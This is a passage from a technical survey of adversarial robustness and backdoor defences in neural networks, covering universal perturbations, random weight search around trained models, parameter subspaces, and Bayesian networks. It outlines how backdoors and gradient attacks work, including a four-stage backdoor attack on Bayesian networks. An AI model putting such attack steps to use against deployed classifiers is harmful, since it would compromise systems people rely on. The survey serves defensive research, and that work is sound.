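minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ × (output on example i) ≥ 1 for every i.

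A candidate solution is a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum. In the example with d = 10,000, the sum of the squared weights is 20,004 for f and 10,001 for g, so g is the better solution to this problem, even though it is less robust to attack.

The general theorem covers m training examples of length √d that are nearly at right angles to each other. It requires m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between any two examples. If neither class is too small, an attacker can then flip the output of *every* candidate solution on every training example, however wide the network is, with a change no longer than a constant times √(d/m). For the same data, there is a network that withstands changes of length proportional to √d. The attacker can use a single perturbation for all the examples, adding or subtracting it according to the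 label, and can compute it from the training data without seeing the network.

These are small datasets, with fewer examples than the input dimension d, and the networks have only one hidden layer. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues tried up to d¹·⁵ examples and widths from 100 to 8,000. One short perturbation still flipped all the examples near the decision margin, which made up at least 92% of the data. However, they drew the labels at random, so the networks had no real pattern to learn.

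Data with a pattern can lead to the same failure. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study k clusters of points whose centres have length √d and lie at right angles, with each cluster belonging to one of two classes. A robust network gives each cluster its own neuron, but gradient descent from small initial weights makes each neuron respond to a weighted average of the centres. An attacker can exploit this by pushing an input a little along every centre at once. A push of √d/k along each of the k centres has a total length of only √(d/k), but its combined effect on an averaging neuron is as large as that of a whole centre. With 100 clusters, the attack is a tenth as long as a centre. Li and colleagues also prove that training on the cluster labels, instead of the two class labels, produces a network that resists changes of length proportional to √d. With this extra information,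 training reaches robust weights and the defender doesn't have to search for them.

Neither paper measures how much of weight space the robust networks fill. A slightly altered f is still robust, so robust networks fill some volume, but it could be a tiny share of the whole. Vardi and colleagues review several theorems showing that ReLU networks with entirely random weights usually have small adversarial perturbations. A defender, however, would start from a trained model that already does the task.

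### A thousand noisy copies

Zhao and colleagues also tried random search around a trained model. They made 1,000 copies of a backdoored network, added Gaussian noise to the weights of each, and measured clean accuracy and attack success. The copies had low accuracy and the trigger still worked on most images, so Zhao and colleagues concluded that random search is unlikely to find a good model. They also ran the test on several architectures, adding noise to each of the two models at the ends of a path. The table gives averages over 50 copies, in percent, for the first and second model.

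| Data and network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 21 / 24 | 97 / 91 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 12 / 10 | 95 / 97 |
| SVHN, VGG | 22 / 16 | 79 / 62 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 13 / 11 | 51 / 42 |

The noise was very large. For each weight, its standard deviation was the absolute difference between the two end models at that weight. A noisy copy therefore lies about as far from the original as the other end model does, but in a random direction. The repaired models on the path were much closer. At t = 0.1, the curve has moved away from the first model by

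0.18(θ − w₁) + 0.01(w₂ − w₁).

If the control point θ is no farther from w₁ than w₂ is, this is less than a fifth of the distance between the two ends. The 1,000 copies were therefore outside the region where the repaired models on the path lay.

The high attack success is also hard to interpret. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a broken network that put every image in the attacker's class would have 10% clean accuracy and 100% attack success, with or without a trigger. The noisy ResNets come close to these figures. Some networks whose backdoors seem to have survived the noise may just be predicting the same class for every image.

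Smaller noise would keep more accuracy, but Manoj and Blum's linear classifier suggests that it would rarely cancel the trigger. In it, the backdoor cη lets the trigger η shift the score by c‖η‖², which is more than any clean score. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to each weight changes the trigger's effect by about σ‖η‖ and the score of a clean image x by about σ‖x‖. For a fair chance of cancelling the trigger, σ must be about c‖η‖, which changes clean scores by about c‖η‖‖x‖. If the image is at least as long as the trigger, this change is at least c‖η‖², so it is also larger than any clean score. With σ a fifth as large, cancelling the trigger takes a draw five standard deviations from the mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries.

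### Guessing around a large pretrained model

Random search does much better on some other problems. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, report that the weights close to those of a large pretrained language model include many settings that are better than the original at a particular task. They measure how many with the solution density,

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

where s is the score on the task, ε is Gaussian noise on the weights, and m is the improvement required. If δ is one in a thousand, 5,000 guesses should find about five good settings. If it is one in a billion, the chance of finding even one is about five in a million.

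Gan and Isola added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each weight of Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The density of good settings rose steadily with model size. These settings were mostly specialized. Among 500 noisy copies scored on seven tasks, those that did well on one task often did badly on others, and more so in the larger models.

Their search procedure, RandOpt, uses no gradients:

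1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on a small set of examples of the task.
3. Keep the K copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new question to all K copies and return the most common answer.

With K = 50 and the same training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. All N copies can run at once, so the search takes little time on enough machines, but answering each later question takes K times as much computation. Gan and Isola find that part of the improvement comes from better-formatted answers, not better reasoning.

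Gan and Isola ran a small experiment that suggests where the specialists come from. They added noise to the weights of a network for continuing curves, and compared how the noisy copies continued a straight line after different kinds of pretraining. With no pretraining, the noise hardly changed the output. After pretraining on many kinds of curve (sine waves, lines, square waves and others), the copies produced many different continuations, some of them close to the line. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect and noise could not improve it. Adding noise seems to select among behaviours the network learned in pretraining. Ordinary training on photographs teaches a network nothing about slightly altered versions of them, so there may be few robust settings near the trained weights.

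### Is the gain in the weights?

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains and then tested how much of the model had to change. It used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The unchanged model solved 66.6% of the puzzles, and a vote of 50 noisy copies solved 90.8%. Adding noise to only one component of a single layer still gave at least 85% of this improvement.

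They then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the model's outputs instead. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit. Each member of the ensemble adds its own list of random numbers to these scores, using the same list at every step and for every question. Selection and voting work as before. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise on all the weights with the same N and K. In a larger comparison of 28 model-task pairs, the two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22, while output noise was better on three and worse on three.

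Much of the gain comes from voting. On Countdown, Dufour and colleagues got 92.1% by sampling ordinary answers from the unchanged OLMo model and taking the majority answer. Averaging the weights of noisy copies into one model gave only 68.4%. Selecting good ensemble members mattered more for weaker models, whose ordinary answers are less reliable. Better weights may still exist near the original weights, as Dufour and colleagues point out, but the improvement doesn't require them.

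Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation for the thickets that also relies on what the model can already do. They trained one constant vector for each layer and added it to the model's internal state on every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised mean accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with far more trainable parameters, reached 74.5%. If adding a constant vector is enough to bring out an ability, random noise on the weights may sometimes have a similar effect. Gröger and colleagues also split the changes made by LoRA into a constant part and a part that varies with the input. The constant part alone was least sufficient on arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables, whose rules the model could learn only from the new data.

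The tasks in these experiments include mathematics, code, story writing, chemistry and question answering, and Dufour and colleagues add image classification under a change of domain. None of them involves an adversarial example or a backdoor trigger. A high density of weight settings near a model that do well at mathematics is therefore not evidence that robust settings are also dense there.

Output noise is also poorly suited to removing a backdoor from an image classifier. Suppose a trigger raises the score of class "0" by 10 points. Subtracting 10 from that score on every image would cancel the trigger, but it would also make the classifier miss most genuine zeros. A defender needs a change that acts only when the trigger is present. Noise on the weights can in principle produce such a change, because its effect on the output depends on the input. However, the evidence from language tasks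 doesn't show that this happens often.

Someone could measure the density for adversarial robustness directly by using robust accuracy as the score s. This would take much more compute, because the attack has to be run separately on every copy. It would also favour copies on which the attack happens to fail. If the attack is weak, the best 50 of 5,000 copies may merely make that attack harder to run, so they would need a second test with stronger attacks. A user who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no score for selecting copies that resist it.

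### Training a whole region

Training can make robust weights common in a region of weight space. *Interpolating Compressed Parameter Subspaces* (Datta and Shadbolt, NeurIPS workshop, 2022) does this by training several copies of a network on differently altered data while pulling their weights together.

In the main experiment, they split CIFAR-10 into three parts and altered each part in its own way. In one version each part had a different backdoor trigger with its own wrong labels, in another a different artistic style, and in a third a different rotation. Three networks started from the same random weights, and each trained on one part with the loss

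L(θᵢ) = classification loss on part i + β × (average cosine distance to the other copies), with β = 1.

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors. It is zero when the vectors point in the same direction, even if their lengths differ.

The trained region consists of blends α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + α₃θ₃, with each coefficient between 0 and 1. Datta and Shadbolt use it in three ways: they take the centre, which is the plain average of the three copies; they average the predictions of 1,000 random blends; or they search for the single blend with the lowest loss on the test data, which they call "max".

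This procedure trains only the corners and relies on their closeness to make the interior good. Unlike path training, it never measures the loss at a blend. The procedure worked for triggers and styles but failed for rotations, where the centre had 19.0% clean accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the best blend.

The penalty does seem to make good blends easier to find. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the networks classified mixtures of images from different tasks. The best blend averaged 53.4% accuracy with the penalty and 38.2% without it, though this test did not involve attacks.

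### How robust is the region?

The next table gives Datta and Shadbolt's main results on CIFAR-10, as accuracy in percent. "Patterns" are random pixel patterns, tested with 100 different examples. The last two columns show averages over the first four tests and over all six.

| Method | Clean | Backdoor | Adversarial | Patterns | Style | Rotation | First four | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
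| Data augmentation | 55.6 | 49.0 | 40.4 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 48.7 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 55.1 | 37.2 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Trigger-trained region, centre | 55.3 | 55.3 | 47.7 | 54.7 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Trigger-trained region, "max" | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 59.3 | 49.1 |
| Style-trained region, centre | 57.5 | 21.2 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 24.2 | 26.1 | 44.9 | 38.3 |
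| Rotation-trained region, centre | 19.0 | 18.1 | 19.0 | 19.3 | 13.1 | 27.4 | 18.9 | 19.3 |

The centre of the trigger-trained region did better than CutMix, a form of data augmentation that pastes patches of one training image into another, by between four and five points on average over the first four tests. The region did far worse on styles and rotations, and CutMix was five points ahead over all six tests. Datta and Shadbolt acknowledge this weakness but describe the region as better on average, which is true only if those two tests are excluded. Training the region on styles did not help it with new styles either.

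Sampling added almost nothing. The ensemble of 1,000 blends from the trigger-trained region scored within half a point of the centre on every test, probably because the copies were nearly parallel and their random blends made much the same predictions. In a plot of one training run, their cosine distances were around 0.001 or less, an angle of under three degrees.

The "max" results look better, but the blend was chosen anew for each test using the test images' labels, which a real user wouldn't have. These results show at most that the region contains a good blend. Even with blends chosen this way, the trigger-trained region only matched data augmentation over the six tests.

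The adversarial test is also flawed. The best blend scored 60.5% under attack, while no blend scored above 57.5% on clean images. An attacker may always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a proper attack can't exceed the same model's accuracy on the same clean images. The attack was probably not recomputed at full strength against each blend. Data augmentation alone also kept 40.4% accuracy under this attack, although it offers little protection against a standard PGD attack.

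The backdoor column is just as hard to use. It gives accuracy rather than attack success, so it doesn't distinguish images the network puts in the attacker's class from images it misclassifies in other ways. The defender also trained the region on known triggers of the same kind, an advantage most users lack.

All of these results come from very small networks, with three convolutional layers of 16 channels each. Datta and Shadbolt stopped training early, at a loss of 1.0, because they had to train so many models on one graphics card. The networks' accuracy on clean images was about 55%, which is lower than the accuracy of RobustBench's leading robust classifier under attack.

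The paper's theorems don't fill the gap. They treat the network as a single number θ multiplied by the input, and use the signed error θx − y as the loss instead of its square. The proof of the first theorem then sets the loss plus the distance penalty to zero and solves for the weights. With x = 1, y = 1 and one other copy fixed at 0, the total is (θ − 1) + θ², which is zero at θ ≈ 0.62. The total is lower at θ = 0, where it is −1, so training would not end at the proof's solution. The general claim that a compressed region holds more good settings rests on the experiments.

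### Several attackers at once

A related method deals with training data from many contributors, several of whom plant backdoors independently. *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) builds on the authors' earlier finding that such attackers interfere with each other. When the data contains many different triggers, the network tends to give a triggered image a more or less random label, so each attacker mostly fails but the network still misclassifies the image. Their defence, Agent Subspace, aims to classify such images correctly.

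It trains one copy of the network per contributor. Copy i trains on everyone's data except contributor i's, so it is never exposed to that contributor's trigger. All the copies start from the same random weights and train in parallel with a cosine-distance penalty, this time with β = 0.05. The defender then uses the centre or an ensemble of 1,000 blends, as before.

A simpler version, agent indexing, skips the blending. It sends each test image to the copy trained without the sender's data, so the defender has to know who sent the image. The table compares these two methods with activation clustering, which groups the network's internal responses to training images and removes the images that look suspicious. Each cell lists percentages for 2, 5 and 10 attackers. Accuracy here means the share of triggered images that get their correct label.

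| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 / 28.5 / 21.0 | 12.5 / 13.5 / 11.5 |
| Activation clustering | 10.7 / 9.4 / 9.1 | 43.0 / 45.0 / 44.8 |
| Agent indexing | 5.5 / 9.0 / 10.4 | 32.0 / 49.5 / 55.8 |
| Agent Subspace | 5.1 / 3.4 / 10.1 | 48.5 / 55.0 / 62.9 |
| Agent Subspace, different random starts | 10.1 / 1.3 / 0.7 | 20.8 / 13.5 / 14.9 |
| Agent Subspace, one contributor's data per copy | 5.8 / 4.8 / 7.9 | 34.1 / 35.8 / 45.8 |

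Agent Subspace had the highest accuracy for every number of attackers, and its attack success rate was no higher than chance, about 10% with ten classes. When the copies started from different random weights instead of the same ones, accuracy on triggered images fell to between 13% and 21%. This is consistent with the barriers between separately trained networks.

The reason the backdoors disappear is less clear. With ten contributors, nine of the ten copies have trained on any given trigger. If a backdoor were a fixed direction added to the weights, as in the linear classifier, the centre would keep 90% of it, so leaving out one contributor at a time can't by itself explain the low attack success. Much of the reduction probably comes from interference between the triggers, which already lowers attack success without a defence. A lone attacker would cause no such interference, and these experiments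 provide little evidence about that case.

One set of results also conflicts with the description of the attack. Datta and Shadbolt vary the share ε of pixels that the trigger replaces with a fixed random pattern. In most of their tests, ε is 40%. At ε = 1 the pattern replaces every pixel, so all images with one attacker's trigger are identical, and no classifier could label more than about a tenth of them correctly. The measured accuracy without a defence is about 10%, but Datta and Shadbolt report 46.1% for Agent Subspace and 32.2% for activation clustering. Either these tests used different images from those described, or the accuracy figures measure something else. The same doubt applies to the other comparisons of accuracy on triggered images.

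The main tests again used a small network, with 15,722 weights. The method also requires control over the original training and a record of which contributor supplied which data. A company that trains on data from several partners might have both, but a user who has downloaded a finished model has neither and would have to train a set of new networks instead of repairing the old one.

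## Do Bayesian neural networks resist attack?

Datta and Shadbolt drew their 1,000 blends uniformly at random from a trained region. A Bayesian neural network also averages the predictions of many weight settings, but it draws them from a probability distribution that favours those that explain the training data well. Several researchers have argued that this averaging protects a network from adversarial examples without adversarial training.

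### A probability distribution over weights

Bayes' rule gives the distribution:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w).

Here w is a point in weight space and D is the training data. The prior, p(w), is a distribution chosen before training, usually a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the training labels. The posterior, p(w | D), is the product of the two, rescaled to add up to one. If L is the usual classification loss averaged over N examples, the likelihood equals exp(−N·L(w)), so weights with high loss are almost never drawn from the posterior.

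To classify an input x, the network averages the predictions of M settings drawn from the posterior:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ p(y | x, wᵢ).

Consider a model with only two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each. Suppose that x₂ is 0 in every training example and that the correct output is always x₁. With enough data, the posterior for w₁ is a narrow peak at 1. The posterior for w₂ is the same as its prior, because w₂ never affects an output in training. Typical samples from the posterior are x₁ + 0.8x₂ and x₁ − 1.3x₂. An attacker can shift the output of either by changing x₂, but the average of many samples is close to x₁, which doesn't depend on x₂.

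### How to draw the samples

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, because the rescaling requires an integral over all of weight space. Researchers use three main approximations instead.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a surface in weight space whose height is −log p(w | D). Each round gives the particle a random push and follows it for many small steps. HMC then either accepts the end point as a new sample or returns to the start, using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. If it runs long enough, HMC draws from the true posterior, but every step needs the gradient over the entire training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data. They spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

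Langevin dynamics is much cheaper. It takes an ordinary training step and adds Gaussian noise ξ,

w ← w + (η/2)·∇ log p(w | D) + √η·ξ,

where η is the step size and a small batch of data supplies an estimate of the gradient. This samples from the true posterior only in the limit of infinitely small steps, as *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) notes. Some recent samplers start from weights that ordinary training has already found and run several chains from different starting points, according to *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026). This would suit a user who has downloaded a finished model.

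Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts each Gaussian's mean and width so that their joint distribution is as close as possible to the posterior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Drawing new samples then takes almost no compute. However, independent Gaussians can't represent correlations between weights, and they normally cover only one mode of the posterior.

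### Why the gradients might cancel

A gradient attack follows the slope of the loss with respect to the input. Suppose that three networks drawn from the posterior have these slopes for two pixels of the same image:

| Network | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 |
| B | −2 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its slope. With ε = 0.1, an attack on A raises pixel 1, lowers pixel 2 and increases A's loss by about 0.4. The same change reduces B's loss by about 0.4 and leaves C's unchanged. The average loss does not change, and the attacker cannot use the average slope to choose a direction.

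*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves that this cancellation happens in an idealised limit. The same group had announced a proof in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), but the later paper describes that proof's key step as a conjecture. The earlier paper showed that for any zero-loss network there is another with the opposite slope, but cancellation also requires the two to be equally probable under the posterior.

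The theorem has three main conditions:

- The network is infinitely wide and has independent Gaussian priors on its weights.
- The prediction is an average over the exact posterior.
- All clean inputs lie in a linear subspace, a flat sheet through the origin with fewer dimensions than the input space.

The slope of the averaged output is then zero in every direction at right angles to the sheet, however much training data there is. Slopes along the sheet disappear only if the loss is close to zero for all clean inputs, which requires a large amount of data.

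The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, a model whose average output has the form

f̄(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ·K(x, xᵢ).

The sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ, the cᵢ are fixed numbers, and K depends only on the inner products x·x, x·xᵢ and xᵢ·xᵢ. If x moves a distance s at right angles to the sheet, every x·xᵢ stays the same and x·x grows by s². Since s² has zero slope at s = 0, so does f̄.

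The same calculation shows why the theorem does not rule out adversarial examples. An average output of 1 − 50s² has zero slope at s = 0 but falls to 0.5 at s = 0.1. PGD can start from a random point near the image, where the theorem doesn't apply. FGSM can succeed at the image itself if the cancellation is slightly incomplete, because it uses only the sign of the slope and so changes a pixel by the same amount whether the slope is 0.001 or 3. Real images also don't lie on a flat sheet, although Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately when only nearby training points affect a prediction.

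This kind of robustness may not require averaging. In the two-weight model, a single network with w₂ = 0 ignores x₂ as well as the average does, and ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would find it. Bortolussi and colleagues ran a small regression test with inputs on a line in the plane. With 512 neurons, the average slope at right angles to the line was 0.013 for an HMC network and 0.12 for an ordinary one, but the ordinary network's slope had also fallen, from 0.43 with 16 neurons.

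### The evidence for robustness

Bortolussi and colleagues then attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. The ℓ∞ bound was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST. Each attack on a Bayesian network averaged the gradients of 50 samples, and PGD took 15 steps. The table gives clean accuracy and the percentage of test images on which each attack failed.

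| Data and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 |

The HMC networks were the most robust, which is consistent with the theorem because HMC approximates the posterior best. They were also six or seven percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary networks.

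PGD did little more damage to the HMC networks than FGSM, which takes a single step. The networks may have been robust, or their gradients may have been too uninformative for PGD to make progress. Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that doesn't need the network's gradients, and found it less effective on Bayesian networks than on ordinary ones. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences in the network's output, so uninformative gradients can make it fail too.

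### Attacking Bayes

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested Bayesian networks more thoroughly in *Attacking Bayes* and found almost no robustness. They used HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, and two kinds of variational inference. Monte Carlo dropout gets its samples by switching off random neurons at prediction time. One kind of variational inference fits a distribution to the network's weights, and the other, function-space variational inference, fits one to its outputs.

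Their PGD attack took 40 steps. Each step used the average prediction of 10 samples, and the network's final prediction averaged 100 samples. The ℓ∞ bounds were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where HMC required too much compute to run.

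| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.3 / 1.1 | 92.3 / 8.0 | 93.5 / 4.7 |
| HMC | 99.3 / 0.6 | 92.3 / 6.7 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 / 0.5 | 93.0 / 5.4 | 94.1 / 4.2 |
| Variational, on weights | 99.2 / 0.6 | 92.6 / 5.5 | 94.8 / 5.3 |
| Variational, on outputs | 99.3 / 0.6 | 92.6 / 5.5 | 93.5 / 5.2 |

Every accuracy under attack is below the 10% expected from random guessing, and the Bayesian networks did no better than the ordinary ones. The bounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are two to three times as large as those Bortolussi and colleagues used, but Feng and colleagues also tried smaller bounds and again found no significant difference between the two kinds of network.

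They then looked for errors in the code behind earlier positive results. The 2020 work on gradient cancellation had reported 97% accuracy for HMC on MNIST under PGD, and 93.8% for variational inference. Once Feng and colleagues had corrected the attack, these fell to 2.2% and 0.07%. They accept the theorem itself and dispute only the experiments. They found these problems:

- **Applying softmax twice.** Softmax converts a network's raw scores into probabilities. Bayesian networks output averaged probabilities, but the attack software expected raw scores and applied softmax again. With ten classes, this turns a prediction of 100% into one of 23%, which weakens the attack. All the evaluations they examined made this mistake.
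- **Numerical overflow.** The networks in the cancellation experiments produced such large scores that the computed gradient was zero for many images. The attack then had nothing to follow, whether or not the true gradients cancelled.
- **The wrong target.** The cancellation experiments averaged the gradients of separate losses instead of attacking the averaged prediction. A 2021 evaluation by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues attacked only one randomly drawn network, with PGD steps thousands of times larger than the permitted change.
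- **Damaged comparison images.** A 2018 test of whether uncertainty reveals adversarial examples included noisy images for comparison. The code cut their pixel values from a scale of 0–255 down to 0–1, which erased most of their content.

The HMC result may not reflect the true posterior, because the runs were short. Feng and colleagues used 20 simulation steps per sample on a network with about 100,000 weights, while Izmailov and colleagues found that tens of thousands of steps per sample improved their results. Networks sampled from the true posterior could therefore still resist attack, but that wouldn't help a user who can't do the longer runs.

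### Can uncertainty expose an attack?

A Bayesian network might still be useful if its samples gave different predictions on adversarial examples, because a user could reject uncertain inputs. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejected clean images first 12.5%.

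Their strongest attack uses 40 steps to make the network wrong and another 40 to make it confident. On MNIST, it reduced the scores of dropout and the two variational methods to between 17% and 28%, much worse than random rejection. HMC still scored 60% on MNIST, so its uncertainty remained slightly informative, but its score fell to 41% on Fashion-MNIST.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) derives attacks that push the whole predictive distribution towards one the attacker has chosen. The attacker can therefore set the reported uncertainty as well as the answer, and needs only samples of the model's predictions and their gradients.

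### Why the attack has to average

Cancellation is rarely complete in practice. Suppose the three networks above also share a small slope of 0.2 for pixel 1 and 0.1 for pixel 2. Their slopes become (3.2, −0.9), (−1.8, 2.1) and (−0.8, −0.9), which average to (0.2, 0.1), so the attacker should raise both pixels. But an attacker who draws one network per step and uses only the signs will lower each pixel in two steps out of three, on average, and more steps will move the pixels further in the wrong direction. Averaging the slopes before taking the signs solves the problem. The random error in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so 100 samples reduce it tenfold.

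What the attacker averages also matters. Let pᵢ be the probability that network i gives to the correct class, and p̄ the average of these. The gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction is

∇(−log p̄) = (1/M) Σᵢ (pᵢ/p̄)·∇(−log pᵢ).

The attack weights each network's gradient in proportion to pᵢ, so it concentrates on the networks that still classify the input correctly. A plain average of the gradients would give the networks it has already fooled as much weight as the others.

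### Adding adversarial training

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined variational inference with adversarial training. They found that a Bayesian network on its own gave no defence, so they trained its weight distribution q on attacked images by maximising

Σᵢ min over δ in S of E_w[ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ, w) ] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues with an average over weights inside it. The second term keeps q close to the prior. The method stores a mean and a width for each weight instead of a single value, and 10 to 20 samples are enough for a prediction.

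Under PGD with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.035, or about 9/255, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.4%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 made little difference in a test on a subset of ImageNet. But the attack drew only one new set of weights at each step.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test with averaged gradients on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. He also retuned the ordinary adversarially trained network, which made it more robust than Liu and colleagues' version. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ordinary network has no random weights, so the PGD attack on it needs no averaging.

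| Network | Clean | One sample per step, 0.035 | Averaged, 0.035 | One sample per step, 0.07 | Averaged, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

Against the averaged attack, Adv-BNN was no more robust than the ordinary network at the smaller bound and less robust at the larger one. Training on averaged attacks gave Adv-BNN a small lead, which Zimmermann attributes to the choice of settings. Most of Adv-BNN's robustness therefore seems to come from adversarial training, and most of its apparent advantage from being tested with a weak attack. It may still improve clean accuracy, which was six points higher than the retuned network's at about the same robustness to the smaller attack. Zimmermann tested only STL-10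 because of problems in the published code for the other datasets.

A more recent test also suggests that training matters most. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked variational networks on MNIST with 50 steps of PGD and an ℓ2 bound of 2. Accuracy fell from 96% to 6% for a network trained only on clean images, and from 97% to 70% for one trained on a random mixture of attacks.

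The randomness that helped in this experiment was in the training images. Conventional adversarial training on one-step attacks kept only 14%, but the figure rose to 67% when Arce and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the attacked images. All their networks were Bayesian, so we can't tell whether an ordinary network would have gained as much from the same training.

### Backdoors in Bayesian networks

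*Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution* (Pan and Mishra, 2022) describes Bayesian networks as inherently immune to backdoors because random weights disturb the response to a trigger. Its own baseline results are mixed. Two existing attacks that reached 100% success on ordinary networks stayed below 25% on Bayesian ones for CIFAR-100, but reached 42% and 60% for Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements.

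The gradient-cancellation argument gives no reason to expect immunity to backdoors. It depends on the training data leaving some directions undetermined, and poisoned examples determine the direction of the trigger. In the two-weight model, suppose an attacker adds many examples with x₂ = 1 and outputs 5 higher than the correct ones. The posterior for w₂ then has a narrow peak near 5. Nearly every sample from the posterior carries the backdoor, so averaging the samples preserves it.

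Pan and Mishra also built an attack that succeeded every time on Iris, MNIST and CIFAR-100. Their attacker trains the model on the user's behalf and works in four stages:

1. Train a normal Bayesian network.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to its output distribution. The negative of this mixture, which they call the reverse distribution, cancels the normal output.
3. Train a smaller Bayesian network to produce the reverse distribution when the trigger is present.
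4. Merge the two networks into one with the original architecture, so that the user sees no extra parts. Each merged weight gets the distribution closest in KL divergence to those it replaces.

The attack works because the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness and can compensate for it. Pan and Mishra regard the merging as a major obstacle that had protected Bayesian networks from earlier attacks. This seems overstated, because adding two independent Gaussian weights gives another Gaussian, whose mean and variance are the sums of the original means and variances. The attack requires control of training, so its success rate doesn't apply to an attacker who can only poison some of the data.

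### Corrupted images

Better sampling doesn't necessarily make a network more robust to accidental changes in its inputs either. Izmailov and colleagues found that their HMC networks beat both ordinary training and ensembles of separately trained networks on normal test data, but did surprisingly badly under domain shift, where the test data differs systematically from the training data (for example, when images are corrupted).

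The two-weight model suggests a possible reason. The samples agree as long as x₂ is 0, but a corruption that changes x₂ moves each sample's output by a different random amount. In a linear model, averaging the outputs cancels these errors. In a deep classifier, the errors pass through further layers and a softmax before averaging, so the average can be wrong.

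## Are flat regions of the loss safer?

A Bayesian network combines many settings of the weights every time it makes a prediction. Training for flatness uses nearby settings only during training, and produces a single network whose loss stays low if its weights change slightly. Researchers hope that such a network will also tolerate small changes to its inputs. Backdoor defenses instead use weight changes to expose and weaken the neurons that respond to a trigger.

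### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The sharpness of a point w in weight space is the largest rise in loss that a change ε of length at most ρ can cause:

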